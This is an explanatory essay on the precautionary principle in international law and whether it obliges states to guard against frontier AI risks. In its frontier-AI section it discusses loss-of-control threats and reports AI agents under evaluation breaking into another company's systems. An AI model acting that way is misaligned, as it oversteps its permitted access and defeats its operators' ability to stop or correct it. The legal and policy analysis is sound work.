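# Does scientific uncertainty excuse delay in guarding against frontier AI risks?

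## What does the rule against delay say?

The precautionary principle is a family of norms about acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Lawyers and officials developed it for pollution, chemicals and vanishing species, where damage often appears years after its cause and proof comes later still. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, a list of 27 principles that governments agreed on at a 1992 United Nations summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under the Principle 15 rule, which is one of the weaker norms in the family, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use incomplete science as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection.

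Some lawyers now want to apply the rule to artificial intelligence. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), count AI's possible threat to human survival among the risks that scientists still debate, and conclude that the rule could in theory require precautionary regulation. Whether that works depends a good deal on the rule's exact wording.

The idea is older than Rio and comes from West German environmental law. Its German name, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, comes from *Vorsorge*, which means taking care in advance, such as by saving for old age. Officials there could already act against a demonstrable danger. A 1974 clean-air statute also required operators of industrial plants to take precautions, using the best available techniques, even where nobody could yet show a concrete danger. Governments brought the idea into their conferences on North Sea pollution in the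 1980s, and by 1992 it was familiar enough to go into the global declaration at Rio.

### The parts of Principle 15

Under Principle 15, states are to apply the "precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities", so the drafters expected less of poor states. Whether this binds states in law is a separate question. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

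The threatened damage must be serious or irreversible, but it need not be both. An oil spill may be serious even if the coast recovers in ten years, while many people would not call the irreversible loss of an obscure beetle serious. Taken literally, "irreversible" would cover nearly everything, since every building site destroys something for good, so anyone applying the rule has to assume the loss must also be important. A precautionary rule's trigger is the minimum seriousness of harm and strength of evidence at which it begins to apply. Principle 15 describes the seriousness loosely and hardly specifies the evidence. "Threat" presumably means something more than an imagined danger, but Principle 15 gives no figure for how strong the evidence must be.

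The rule also assumes that knowledge is incomplete. It refers to a lack of "full" certainty, so a government breaks the rule if it waits for complete proof, but not obviously if it asks for some evidence, or even quite a lot.

Principle 15 rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, but it leaves other reasons open and does not itself order action. Suppose a factory discharges a solvent into a river, and a few laboratory studies suggest but do not prove that the solvent makes fish sterile. A filter is on the market, and the environment minister decides not to require it yet. The rule forbids the delay if the minister's reason is that the country should wait until the studies agree. It allows the delay if the minister has learned that the filter does not catch this solvent, that a harmless substitute will be on sale by spring at half the price, or that the filter costs far more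 than the fishery is worth.

Last, the measures must be cost-effective. This condition causes most of the difficulty because the term has two common meanings. To an economist, a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way of reaching a given goal. Governments used the term in roughly that sense in the climate convention they opened for signature at the same summit, where they tied it to securing global benefits at the lowest cost. On this reading, someone chooses a level of protection and then compares the prices of reaching it. The probability of the harm isn't part of that comparison, and the definition leaves open how to choose the level.

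In political talk, "cost-effective" more often means that the benefits exceed the costs, and then probability comes back in. Let *p* be the probability of the damage, *D* its size in money, *r* the share of it that the measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure passes when

*p* × *r* × *D* > *C*.

If sterile fish would cost the towns along the river 100 million, and the filter would prevent half of that at a cost of 1 million, the filter passes whenever *p* is above 2 per cent. A minister may ask whether *p* is above 2 per cent, but violates the rule by refusing to act until the studies put *p* close to 100 per cent. On this reading, scientific doubt still counts in the calculation, but it is not sufficient by itself to justify delay. If nobody can say whether *p* is nearer to 0.1 per cent or 10, the calculation gives no answer, and the rule gives little help.

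The rule also does not specify what the uncertainty has to be about. The drafters plainly had in mind doubt about the damage, but there can also be doubt about whether the remedy works. If the rule covered both, a government could not justify delay by saying that a safeguard is unproven. The narrower reading, which covers only doubt about the damage, seems better, because a measure can hardly count as cost-effective if nobody has good reason to think it works. The choice of reading matters little for river filters, which engineers can test in an afternoon, but it matters a lot for AI, where researchers understand many of the safeguards about as poorly as the dangers.

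### Stronger forms

Ten years before Rio, the United Nations General Assembly (1982) adopted the World Charter for Nature by 111 votes to 1, with the United States voting against. Eighteen states abstained, 14 of them from Latin America and the Caribbean. The Secretariat later learned that Mexico, one of the 14, had meant to vote in favour.

Paragraph 11 of the United Nations text covers, among other things, activities that are likely to pose a significant risk to nature. Their proponents must first examine them exhaustively and show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. And "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". In Principle 15, governments agreed at Rio not to cite uncertainty against a safeguard. The Charter goes further and makes uncertainty enough on its own to stop an activity. The solvent factory would not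 open until scientists understood what the solvent does to fish, whatever the price of a filter. Scientists fully understand the effects of very few activities, so a government that applied the sentence literally would have to stop many of them.

The other well-known strong form came from a private meeting in January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners gathered 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they agreed that precautionary measures should be taken whenever an activity raises "threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if some links of cause and effect remain unproved, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. They did not require the harm to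 be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective.

The participants wanted to move the burden of proof because, they argued, the existing rules gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the hard task of proving which product had harmed them. That is a fair complaint about chemicals. But the remedy is demanding, because proponents must prove a negative by showing that there is no harm. The participants softened it a little by asking for an open process that examines the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

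Even a strong form of precaution need not end in a ban. Andy Stirling (2016), who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, describes precaution as "steering innovation, not blocking it", with regulators taking time to gather better information and consider other ways of meeting the same need. This delays the activity while people study it, whereas Principle 15 is about delaying the safeguard. Arguments over precaution fairly often go wrong because each side has a different one of these delays in mind. An objection to halting a technology until it is proved safe does not apply to Principle 15, which only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for leaving the technology unguarded.

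### Four states of knowledge

"Lack of full scientific certainty" covers several different conditions. Economists have separated two of them since 1921, when Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Later writers added other conditions.

Asbestos is the standard example of a hazard with known probabilities. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency, classes it as a risk in Knight's sense from 1965 onwards, because doctors knew which diseases it caused and roughly how often. Regulators need no special principle to act against such a hazard, and the Agency calls this kind of action prevention.

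Antibiotics in animal feed are an example of a risk with an unknown probability. By the Agency's dating, scientists knew from 1969 that the harm would be bacteria resistant to the drugs doctors use on people, but they could not say how likely it was.

Sometimes nobody has even thought of the harm, a condition the Agency calls ignorance. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless until 1974, when chemists linked them to the loss of the ozone layer. Regulators can't guard against a particular danger that no one has imagined, but they can watch for features that tend to go with unexpected harm. For example, a chemical that persists for decades deserves more suspicion than one that breaks down in a week.

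Experts may also disagree over whether there is a threat at all. Genetically modified crops divided scientists in this way, and the British government's science review of 2003 set out the divergent views instead of averaging them. Stirling, who sat on the review, recalls in *Keep it complex* (2010) that one description of the result was "neither a red nor a green light". He calls this condition ambiguity, a term he also applies to disputes over which question to ask, such as whether to ask if a crop is safe or if it is worse than what farmers grow now.

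A hazard can move from one condition to another. Before 1959 the link between asbestos and the cancer mesothelioma belonged under ignorance, but by 1965 asbestos was a clear case of risk. The conditions are also harder to tell apart than they seem. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of risk assessment. Many reported tiny margins of error or none, but together their results differed by several orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

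The Principle 15 rule matters most when the probabilities are unknown or experts disagree. When people know the probabilities, little uncertainty remains to justify delay, and when nobody has imagined the harm, there is no identified "threat" to trigger the rule. The drafters did not specify how small a chance of harm is enough. *The Idea of Precaution*, a paper on the ethics of regulating biotechnology, examines the most demanding answer, that people have a duty to prevent or limit damage even if they know only that its probability is greater than zero.

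### Frontier AI and the evidence dilemma

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming and operating a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest the field has to a shared scientific assessment. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

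Frontier models can find weaknesses in software and write malicious code, so criminals and hostile states can use them for cyberattacks, and some already do. Models can also give people information about biological weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. Those companies did not wait for proof of harm, and so in effect acted as the Principle 15 rule would have a government act.

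The remaining danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so their definition comes close to requiring irreversibility. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, defines it more broadly in its release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

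Experts disagree about this danger, as they once did about modified crops. Some think human extinction is a plausible result. Others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities. The UN panel wrote after an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People stopped that incident, so it does not meet the stricter definition. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declines to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

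Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in poor rules, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. The dilemma arises because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Evidence of harm also comes slowly, partly because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and partly because developers keep much of what they know to themselves.

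Principle 15 mainly addresses one side of this dilemma. Under it, a government may not require conclusive evidence before acting. The only protection against the opposite mistake, a hasty rule that does no good and is hard to repeal, is the requirement that measures be cost-effective, and officials would have to judge that on the same thin evidence.

Some safeguards largely avoid the problem because their other benefits cover their cost, so they are worth having even if the feared danger proves small. In climate policy, these are called no-regrets measures. Multi-factor authentication, which makes a user confirm a login by a second route, is a likely example. Bengio and colleagues list it among the defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and it also keeps ordinary thieves out of accounts however many new attackers AI brings.

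## Is the rule binding international law?

The Rio Declaration is not binding by itself. Governments adopted it as a statement of policy, and the word "shall" in Principle 15 does not change that. If the Principle 15 rule binds states, it does so as treaty law, custom or a general principle of law. These are the main sources of law in the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law, and it can bind a state that has signed no treaty. General principles are ideas common to most national legal systems, such as good faith, and judges mostly use them to fill gaps.

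Several treaties require precaution, but only from their members and only on the subjects they cover. The rule has a weaker claim to be customary law, because neither the International Court of Justice nor the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has declared it a customary rule in its own right. But both now treat precaution as part of an older customary duty to prevent environmental harm, which is the closest it comes to binding all states.

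### What the treaties require

The most widely accepted treaty text is Article 3(3) of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, an agreement from the Rio summit that nearly every state has joined. The article states that parties "should" take precautionary measures, and it repeats the Principle 15 rule with "should not" in place of "shall not".

Treaty drafters normally write "shall" for an obligation and "should" for a recommendation. The ICJ's judges read treaties the same way. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), which contains their ruling on climate change, they took "shall" in the Paris Agreement's clause on funding for developing countries as a sign that the clause is binding. In 1992, however, governments used "shall" in the declaration, which is not binding, and "should" in the treaty.

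Article 3(3) still has some legal effect. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement incorporate it by reference, and the judges held that principles of this kind, though not "standalone obligations" within the climate treaties, guide the interpretation of the obligations those treaties contain. For example, each party to the Paris Agreement must prepare a national climate plan that reflects its highest possible ambition, and a government could presumably not defend a weak plan by pointing to gaps in the climate models. Another state would have to accuse it of breaching the duty about plans, though, and not Article 3(3).

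Some other treaties are firmer. The 1992 convention on the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic obliges its members to apply the precautionary principle. A 1995 agreement on fish stocks that cross national boundaries obliges states to apply the precautionary approach and forbids them to postpone conservation measures because scientific information is lacking. But these duties cover only marine pollution and certain fish stocks. No treaty applies the rule to dangerous activities in general.

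Governments have also argued since Rio over whether to call precaution a "principle" or an "approach". The argument came up at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s, when the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Europeans defended the ban partly by claiming that the precautionary principle was already customary law, or at least a general principle of law. The United States replied that it was not customary law and was more an approach than a principle. Canada called it an emerging principle that might one day become law.

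The verb in a treaty is a better guide to whether a state has a duty than the label "precautionary principle" or "precautionary approach". The dispute over the labels rests on the idea that a court can apply a principle against a government, while an approach is a policy that a government may choose or drop. The texts don't really support that distinction. The 1995 fish stocks agreement uses "approach" and makes it compulsory, and a treaty could just as well recommend a principle. The ICJ now writes "precautionary approach or principle" each time, without choosing between them.

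### Four rulings, 1999 to 2024

To establish a custom, a court should find that states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it. In practice, judges often rely on what earlier judges have said, so the history of precaution as custom consists largely of a few rulings.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea came close to the question in the Southern Bluefin Tuna cases of 1999. Australia, Japan and New Zealand shared quotas for a badly depleted tuna species but could not agree on new limits. Japan began an experimental fishing programme on top of its quota, arguing that the extra catch would show whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand asked for an interim order stopping the programme during arbitration. The judges said that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence but that the parties should act with "prudence and caution",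 and they ordered all three countries to keep to the last agreed quotas.

The order protected the fish despite scientific doubt, so it was precautionary in substance, but it did not use that word. One of the judges, Tullio Treves, wrote separately that he understood his colleagues' reluctance to decide whether precaution was customary law, and that caution was in any case part of the idea of an interim order. His second point limits what anyone can conclude from the case, because interim orders exist to stop things from getting worse before anyone knows who is right. A year later the arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction and cancelled the order.

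In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina complained to the ICJ that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on the river that forms their border. It argued that their treaty on the river took a precautionary approach, and that Uruguay therefore had to prove its mill would not cause significant damage. The Wingspread participants had called for this shift in the burden of proof in 1998, but the court rejected it. In paragraph 164, the court accepted that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" when reading the treaty, but said this did not reverse the burden of proof. It applied the usual rule that whoever alleges a fact must prove it. Argentina showed that Uruguay had failed to notify it properly, but lost its claim about pollution.

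In 2011, the Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber gave precaution much more legal weight. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, had asked what obligations a state has when it sponsors a mining company there. Nobody had yet mined the deep seabed commercially, and scientists knew little about what mining would do to it. The Authority's regulations told sponsoring states to apply the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, and the Chamber said that this turned a non-binding principle into a binding obligation.

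In paragraph 131, the judges added that precaution is an integral part of a sponsoring state's general obligation of due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply. Due diligence is the standard of care a state must meet in preventing harm, and courts judge it by the state's effort rather than the result. A sponsoring state would fail to meet this standard if it disregarded "plausible indications" of risk, even if the scientific evidence was insufficient.

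In paragraph 135, the Chamber said that so many treaties had adopted Principle 15 that they had "initiated a trend" towards making the precautionary approach customary law. Supporters of precaution often quote this sentence, but it describes a rule that had not yet become custom. If the judges had thought it was already customary law, they would presumably have said so.

The Tribunal returned to the subject in its climate opinion of May 2024, after a group of small island states asked what the Convention on the Law of the Sea required of governments. The Convention does not mention precaution, but in paragraph 213 the judges found it implicit in the definition of marine pollution, which covers substances likely to do harm as well as those that already have. They said that states do not need scientific certainty to decide which measures are necessary, and that where certainty is missing, states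 must apply the precautionary approach in regulating greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. In paragraph 242 they again tied precaution to due diligence, saying that a state falls short if it disregards or does not adequately account for the risks of activities under its control, even where the evidence on probability and severity is insufficient. The language was stronger than in 2011, but the opinion interpreted only one treaty, which the United States, among others, has never joined.

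### The duty to prevent harm

Due diligence is the standard for a customary duty much older than Principle 15. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. The arbitrators in the Trail Smelter case ruled in 1941 that no state has the right to let its territory be the source of such injury to a neighbour, if the case is serious and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. Under that test, a government could still wait for scientific proof, because doubt about the injury was a valid defence.

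Courts have since loosened the formula considerably. The ICJ said in 1996 that the duty also protects areas beyond any state's control. In 2025 it held that a risk of significant harm is enough to trigger the duty, even if no harm has happened yet. Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, regards this as a needed correction. In Pulp Mills, and in a later dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the judges had seemed to think that a state that skipped its precautions violated the duty only if damage followed. They now say that a failure to act can be wrongful even if it causes no harm. Without that correction, precaution would have little place in the duty, because the uncertainty would usually be over by the time a court could find a breach.

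The duty requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it, but not to succeed. Those means include passing laws, enforcing them, and monitoring private companies as well as public bodies. Courts expect more of a rich state with a capable administration than of a poor one. Because the standard is reasonable care, judges can read many requirements into it, and that is how precaution became part of the duty. The duty concerns the environment, so whether it or anything like it covers other dangers, such as frontier AI, is a separate question.

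### The ICJ's 2025 opinion

The General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires of states on climate change, and the judges answered on 23 July 2025. They considered several environmental principles and did not treat them all alike. They held that the duty to co-operate in protecting the environment is customary law, citing state practice. They noted the "continuous and uncontested universal recognition" of sustainable development. They left "polluter pays", the idea that whoever pollutes should bear the cost, out of the applicable law.

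The ICJ gave precaution one paragraph at this stage. The judges quoted Principle 15, noted that the climate treaties also call for precaution, and placed it among the "guiding principles" for interpreting and applying other rules. They did not ask whether states follow it in practice or believe that the law requires it. Nor did they call it a general principle of law, although a few paragraphs earlier they had quoted an older judgment that describes equity as one. So the ICJ, too, gave no support to the European claim in the hormones dispute that precaution is at least a general principle.

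The passages on due diligence matter more. Paragraph 275 adopts a formula from the Tribunal's 2024 opinion, under which whether an activity poses a risk of significant harm depends on the combined probability and severity of the harm. As either rises, the law requires more care. This resembles multiplying probability by damage in cost-benefit analysis, but the judges set no figures and no minimum, so a small chance of an enormous harm could count. They did not say how small that chance could be or what evidence of it would be needed.

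Under paragraph 283, the standard becomes more demanding for every state where generally recognised science makes significant harm highly probable. Weaker evidence therefore seems to make it less demanding. A government that pleads uncertainty may not escape the duty, but it can reasonably claim that the duty is lighter. The paragraph also requires states to actively seek the scientific information they need to assess the harm, so a government cannot reduce its obligations by remaining ignorant. The judges excuse states that lack the resources to obtain the science or act on it.

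Under paragraph 286, states should use readily available technologies against a risk, and the cost of those technologies may be crucial to what one can reasonably expect of a particular state. If a technology may pose further risks, states should use it "with prudence and caution", the phrase from the tuna case. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, suggests that this warning could cover schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and reads it as a warning against states acting alone. The paragraph is about means, not delay, but it helps with a question that Principle 15 leaves open, whether doubts about the remedy count in the same way as doubts about the danger. The judges treat the two differently, taking doubt about a remedy as a reason for care in using it.

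The ICJ sets out the rule against delay in paragraphs 293 and 294. Where reliable scientific evidence of a risk exists, states "are required" to take appropriate measures, but in the face of scientific uncertainty, they "should also not refrain from or delay" preventive action. Foster calls the ICJ unequivocal on this point. That slightly overstates the case, because the court used "should" and its judges treat "shall" as the mark of an obligation.

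The next paragraph is firmer and supports Foster's reading more strongly. The judges agree with the Seabed Disputes Chamber that a state that disregards plausible indications of a risk does not meet its obligation of due diligence. They also widened the Chamber's 2011 statement, which concerned states that sponsor deep-sea miners. The United Nations text applies it to the duty to prevent significant harm, which every state owes.

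The ICJ recognised a customary duty to prevent harm and concluded that precaution, "where applicable, guides" states in working out the conduct this duty requires. Precaution is therefore part of the test for whether a state has met the duty, but the ICJ did not recognise it as a separate customary rule. A state that ignores a danger because the science is unsettled can breach the duty to prevent harm, but it cannot breach precaution alone.

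According to Foster, Judge Hilary Charlesworth's separate opinion emphasises and clarifies the role of the precautionary principle and relates it to environmental impact assessment, the study of a project's likely effects that a government carries out or orders before giving permission. The link is sensible because governments mostly meet scientific uncertainty when someone applies for a permit, and the ICJ already treats assessment as a legal requirement for projects that may do significant harm across a border. It also gives precaution a concrete first step, which is to study the risk before allowing the activity. However, a separate opinion represents only its author's view, and the ICJ itself connected the two only loosely.

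### What doubters can say

The clearest judicial doubts come from trade law. In its 1998 report on the hormones dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body noted that some regard precaution as customary environmental law (paragraph 123). It found it "less than clear" that WTO members had widely accepted precaution as such, and thought that deciding the question was unnecessary and probably imprudent. It did find precaution reflected in parts of the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. But precaution could not override the agreement's requirement that a trade restriction rest on a risk assessment, and the Europeans lost.

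A WTO panel considered the question again in 2006, after the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that Europe had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The panel observed that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law, and it also declined to decide the point. It held that incomplete or evolving science did not in itself justify delaying the approval decisions. That delay was in answering companies that wanted to sell the crops, not in adopting a safeguard.

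Both WTO rulings are older than the 2011 opinion, so the panel might word its remark about the lack of authority differently today. But the WTO's hesitation on the narrow question of whether precaution is custom in its own right still reflects the law, since even the ICJ has not said that it is.

A further difficulty is that, under a widely accepted doctrine, a state that objects clearly and consistently while a custom is forming is not bound by it. The United States has long resisted the claim that precaution is custom. According to a commentary reproduced in Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke (2025), *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions*, the United States, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Australia were among the large emitters that argued in the climate proceedings that only the climate treaties should count. The ICJ rejected that argument. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International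 Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, concludes that customary duties on climate will therefore still bind the United States after it has left the Paris Agreement.

Treating precaution as part of the duty to prevent harm weakens the objectors' position, because hardly anyone rejects that duty. The ICJ recorded that participants generally agreed the duty exists, though some denied that it covers climate change. A government that accepts a duty of reasonable care would have to argue that such care does not include attention to uncertain dangers, which is harder than objecting to a new rule.

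Another objection is that the rulings most favourable to precaution, the 2011, 2024 and 2025 opinions, are all advisory. They answer questions from international bodies, decide no dispute between states, and do not bind anyone as a judgment binds the parties to a case. Pulp Mills is the only final judgment between states in this line of rulings, and it gave precaution the least support.

Hunter and colleagues call the label "non-binding" misleading because an advisory opinion states what the law is, and that law may contain binding obligations. They add that even ordinary ICJ judgments do not set binding precedents, and that if a state ignores its obligations, an opponent may later cite the opinion against it in court. In the Inter-American human rights system, many states expect their officials to follow the regional court's advisory opinions. The argument seems right up to a point. The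 ICJ's opinion is very good evidence of what the law requires, though only evidence, and a national court would need a strong reason to depart from it. The evidence is thinner on precaution than on most other points. The judges agreed unanimously on the opinion's formal conclusions, which say that states must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm but do not mention precaution.

The most serious objection is that the ICJ did not need precaution to reach its result. The judges based their stringent standard of care on a risk to the climate that they regarded as "indisputably established". Paragraphs 293 and 294 concern a situation that, by the judges' own account, was not before them. If a later case involves a danger that experts dispute, a court may treat these paragraphs as passing remarks and read them narrowly. The 2011 opinion is the better authority here because the Chamber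 was dealing with an industry whose effects were unknown, but it covered only that industry and states that had chosen to sponsor it. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, points out that the ICJ deduced its climate duty from earlier, more general rulings. The ICJ's account of precaution is also deduced, from Principle 15 and the 2011 opinion, and does not rest on a survey of what states do.

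### A duty to act or permission to act

In law, precaution can be a permission or a duty. A permission lets a government act before there is proof, while a duty requires it to act, or at least forbids it to use the lack of proof as an excuse for not acting. The two are easy to confuse because both describe a government acting under uncertainty.

A state rarely needs permission to protect its own people or environment unless the safeguard would break another rule, most often a trade rule. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health gives limited permission. Where scientific evidence is insufficient, a member may provisionally restrict imports, but it must seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms, gives broader permission. Under it, a lack of scientific certainty shall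 not prevent a country from deciding on an import so as to avoid possible harm, but the clause does not require the country to refuse the import.

The trade rulings concerned whether precaution permitted Europe to restrict imports without meeting the ordinary requirements. The WTO's judges refused to allow this, but they did not decide whether a state must guard its neighbours against an uncertain danger. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, the Tribunal in 2024 and the ICJ in 2025 addressed that question, and all three support a duty. The tuna order also imposed one while it was in force. Pulp Mills supports only the use of precaution in interpreting a treaty.

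Suppose the factory with the solvent that may sterilise fish stands just upstream of a border, and the country downstream sues. Under Pulp Mills, the downstream country has to prove its case, since precaution does not shift that burden. But it now has to show only that there were plausible indications of a risk of significant harm, perhaps the few laboratory studies, and that the upstream government disregarded them. It does not have to show that the solvent makes fish sterile, and the upstream government can't defend itself by saying that the studies disagree.

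If the downstream country seeks compensation for dead fisheries, however, the ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. In exceptional cases, judges may estimate a lump sum when the extent of the damage is uncertain, but not when nobody can show that the solvent caused it. Scientific uncertainty is therefore still a good defence against paying for the damage, even though it is a poor defence for having done nothing.

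If the upstream government instead read the studies, paid for better ones, tested the river every month, and decided to wait a year before requiring the filter, it would not be disregarding the risk. It is much harder to say whether it would be doing enough, and Mayer finds that the ICJ offers little guidance on this. Judge Georg Nolte, in a declaration attached to the opinion, rejects the idea that courts could derive fixed emission cuts from the customary duty alone, because they would then be making climate policy.

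Mayer suggests that courts look for signs of diligence, such as whether a state has assessed the risk, set targets, passed measures that fit them and kept its treaty promises. If a state repeatedly fails to do such things, a court could presume that it is not being diligent and leave it to show otherwise. That would shift part of the burden of proof to the state because of its own conduct, not because of precaution. The ICJ moved partly in this direction for states outside the climate treaties. If they do not co-operate in an equivalent way, they bear the "full burden" of showing that their policies meet their customary duties.

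On this approach, a government that never investigated a plausible danger would have a weak case in court. A court would find it much harder to condemn a government that investigated, kept records and chose a cheap or slow response, especially if the evidence was weak at the time.

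## Does existing law already oblige states to act on frontier AI?

No international court has ruled on whether states must guard against the dangers of frontier AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law already obliges them to. They concentrate on human extinction, and they look to the law because they doubt that companies and countries racing one another will restrain themselves. Their argument goes like this:

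1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it covers other grave dangers as well as damage to the environment.
2. Extinction would be irreversible, and many experts think AI could cause it. The risk is above zero, so it triggers the principle, and scientific disagreement does not excuse inaction.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats that private companies create.
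4. Precaution is part of that obligation, so it covers grave threats that are still uncertain.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

If human rights law contains its own duty of precaution, it matters less whether precaution is also a general principle. Otherwise the argument must rely on precaution from environmental law, and depends heavily on how broadly that principle applies.

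### Does precaution stop at the environment?

Druzin and colleagues list environmental treaties and state practice, and infer that precaution is among the general principles of international environmental law. In their conclusion, they call it a general principle of international law as a whole. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion supports the narrower claim at most. Other writers also use the broader phrase. *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, for example, describes precaution as having become "a new general principle of international law" within a decade. But a principle can bind every state and still cover only one subject, as freedom of navigation covers only ships.

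In *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law* (2009), the Dutch environmental lawyer Arie Trouwborst argued, as he had in 2007, that the precautionary principle in general international law protects only the environment, and people only so far as they benefit from that protection. Within that limit, he thinks the core of the principle is already customary law and obliges states to act. Principle 15 refers to protecting the environment, and the European Union tried and failed to get governments to add human health at a 2002 summit in Johannesburg. In the hormones dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body was unwilling to give the principle much weight outside environmental law.

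Trouwborst also separates precautionary thinking from the legal principle. In 2002 President George W. Bush argued that the United States could not wait for final proof of Iraq's weapons, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. The reasoning was precautionary, but the United States does not usually invoke the precautionary principle in security matters. States have long taken precautions over health and security without claiming that the principle required them, so their caution is poor evidence of a customary legal rule.

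The best reply available to Druzin and colleagues is that treaties already apply precaution to human health. WTO rules allow provisional import restrictions to protect health. The Cartagena Protocol mentions human health alongside biodiversity, and a 2001 convention on persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that last for years, also mentions it. Trouwborst regards these two environmental treaties as exceptions, and notes that they protect health from environmental harm. They show that states can extend precaution when they want to. But states did so by writing it into the treaties, and no treaty yet does this for extinction from AI.

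Druzin and colleagues also point out that the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns", and that the earlier Stockholm Declaration of 1972 links the environment to the right to life. These passages explain why governments protect the environment, but they don't show that governments agreed to take precautions against every other threat to human life.

Trouwborst has the stronger argument, because the later rulings on precaution that Druzin and colleagues cite mostly come from environmental disputes or from the EU's own courts. Even under his limit, the environmental rule could plausibly apply if someone used a model to design a virus that spread through wildlife, but it could not apply if someone used the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

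### Is a non-zero risk enough?

A risk above zero is not enough to trigger a duty to act, since almost anything has some chance of ending in disaster. Trouwborst's definition of the customary duty requires "reasonable grounds for concern", and he adds that not every chance of harm calls for action. The ICJ's "plausible indications" standard is similar.

A better argument available to Druzin and colleagues is that many leading AI researchers are seriously worried. Druzin and colleagues quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991 that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The researchers' worry could meet Trouwborst's test if it rests on good reasons, but whether it does depends more on the evidence than on the law.

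Even then, the response has to be proportional. Trouwborst, like the ICJ, holds that a larger risk calls for stricter action and that research or an impact assessment can count as precaution. Druzin and colleagues go much further at one point, suggesting that governments should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harm. This is close to the strong rule in the World Charter for Nature. They concede that shifting the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ refused to do so in Pulp Mills.

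### The right to life

The right to life appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined, and in regional treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights. Druzin and colleagues also count it as customary law. The right forbids the state to take life arbitrarily, but this prohibition doesn't help much with frontier AI, because human rights treaties bind states, while private companies build most frontier models.

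States must also protect people from threats from sources other than the state. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a mudslide in the Caucasus, so the threat need not be human. The duty could presumably also cover an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. It is harder to say how certain the threat must be before the duty applies.

The strictest test comes from a 1998 case against Britain, in which a schoolteacher had shot a pupil and killed the boy's father. The European Court of Human Rights held that the police would have failed in their duty only if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of a particular person. Nobody can say that extinction from AI poses such a risk.

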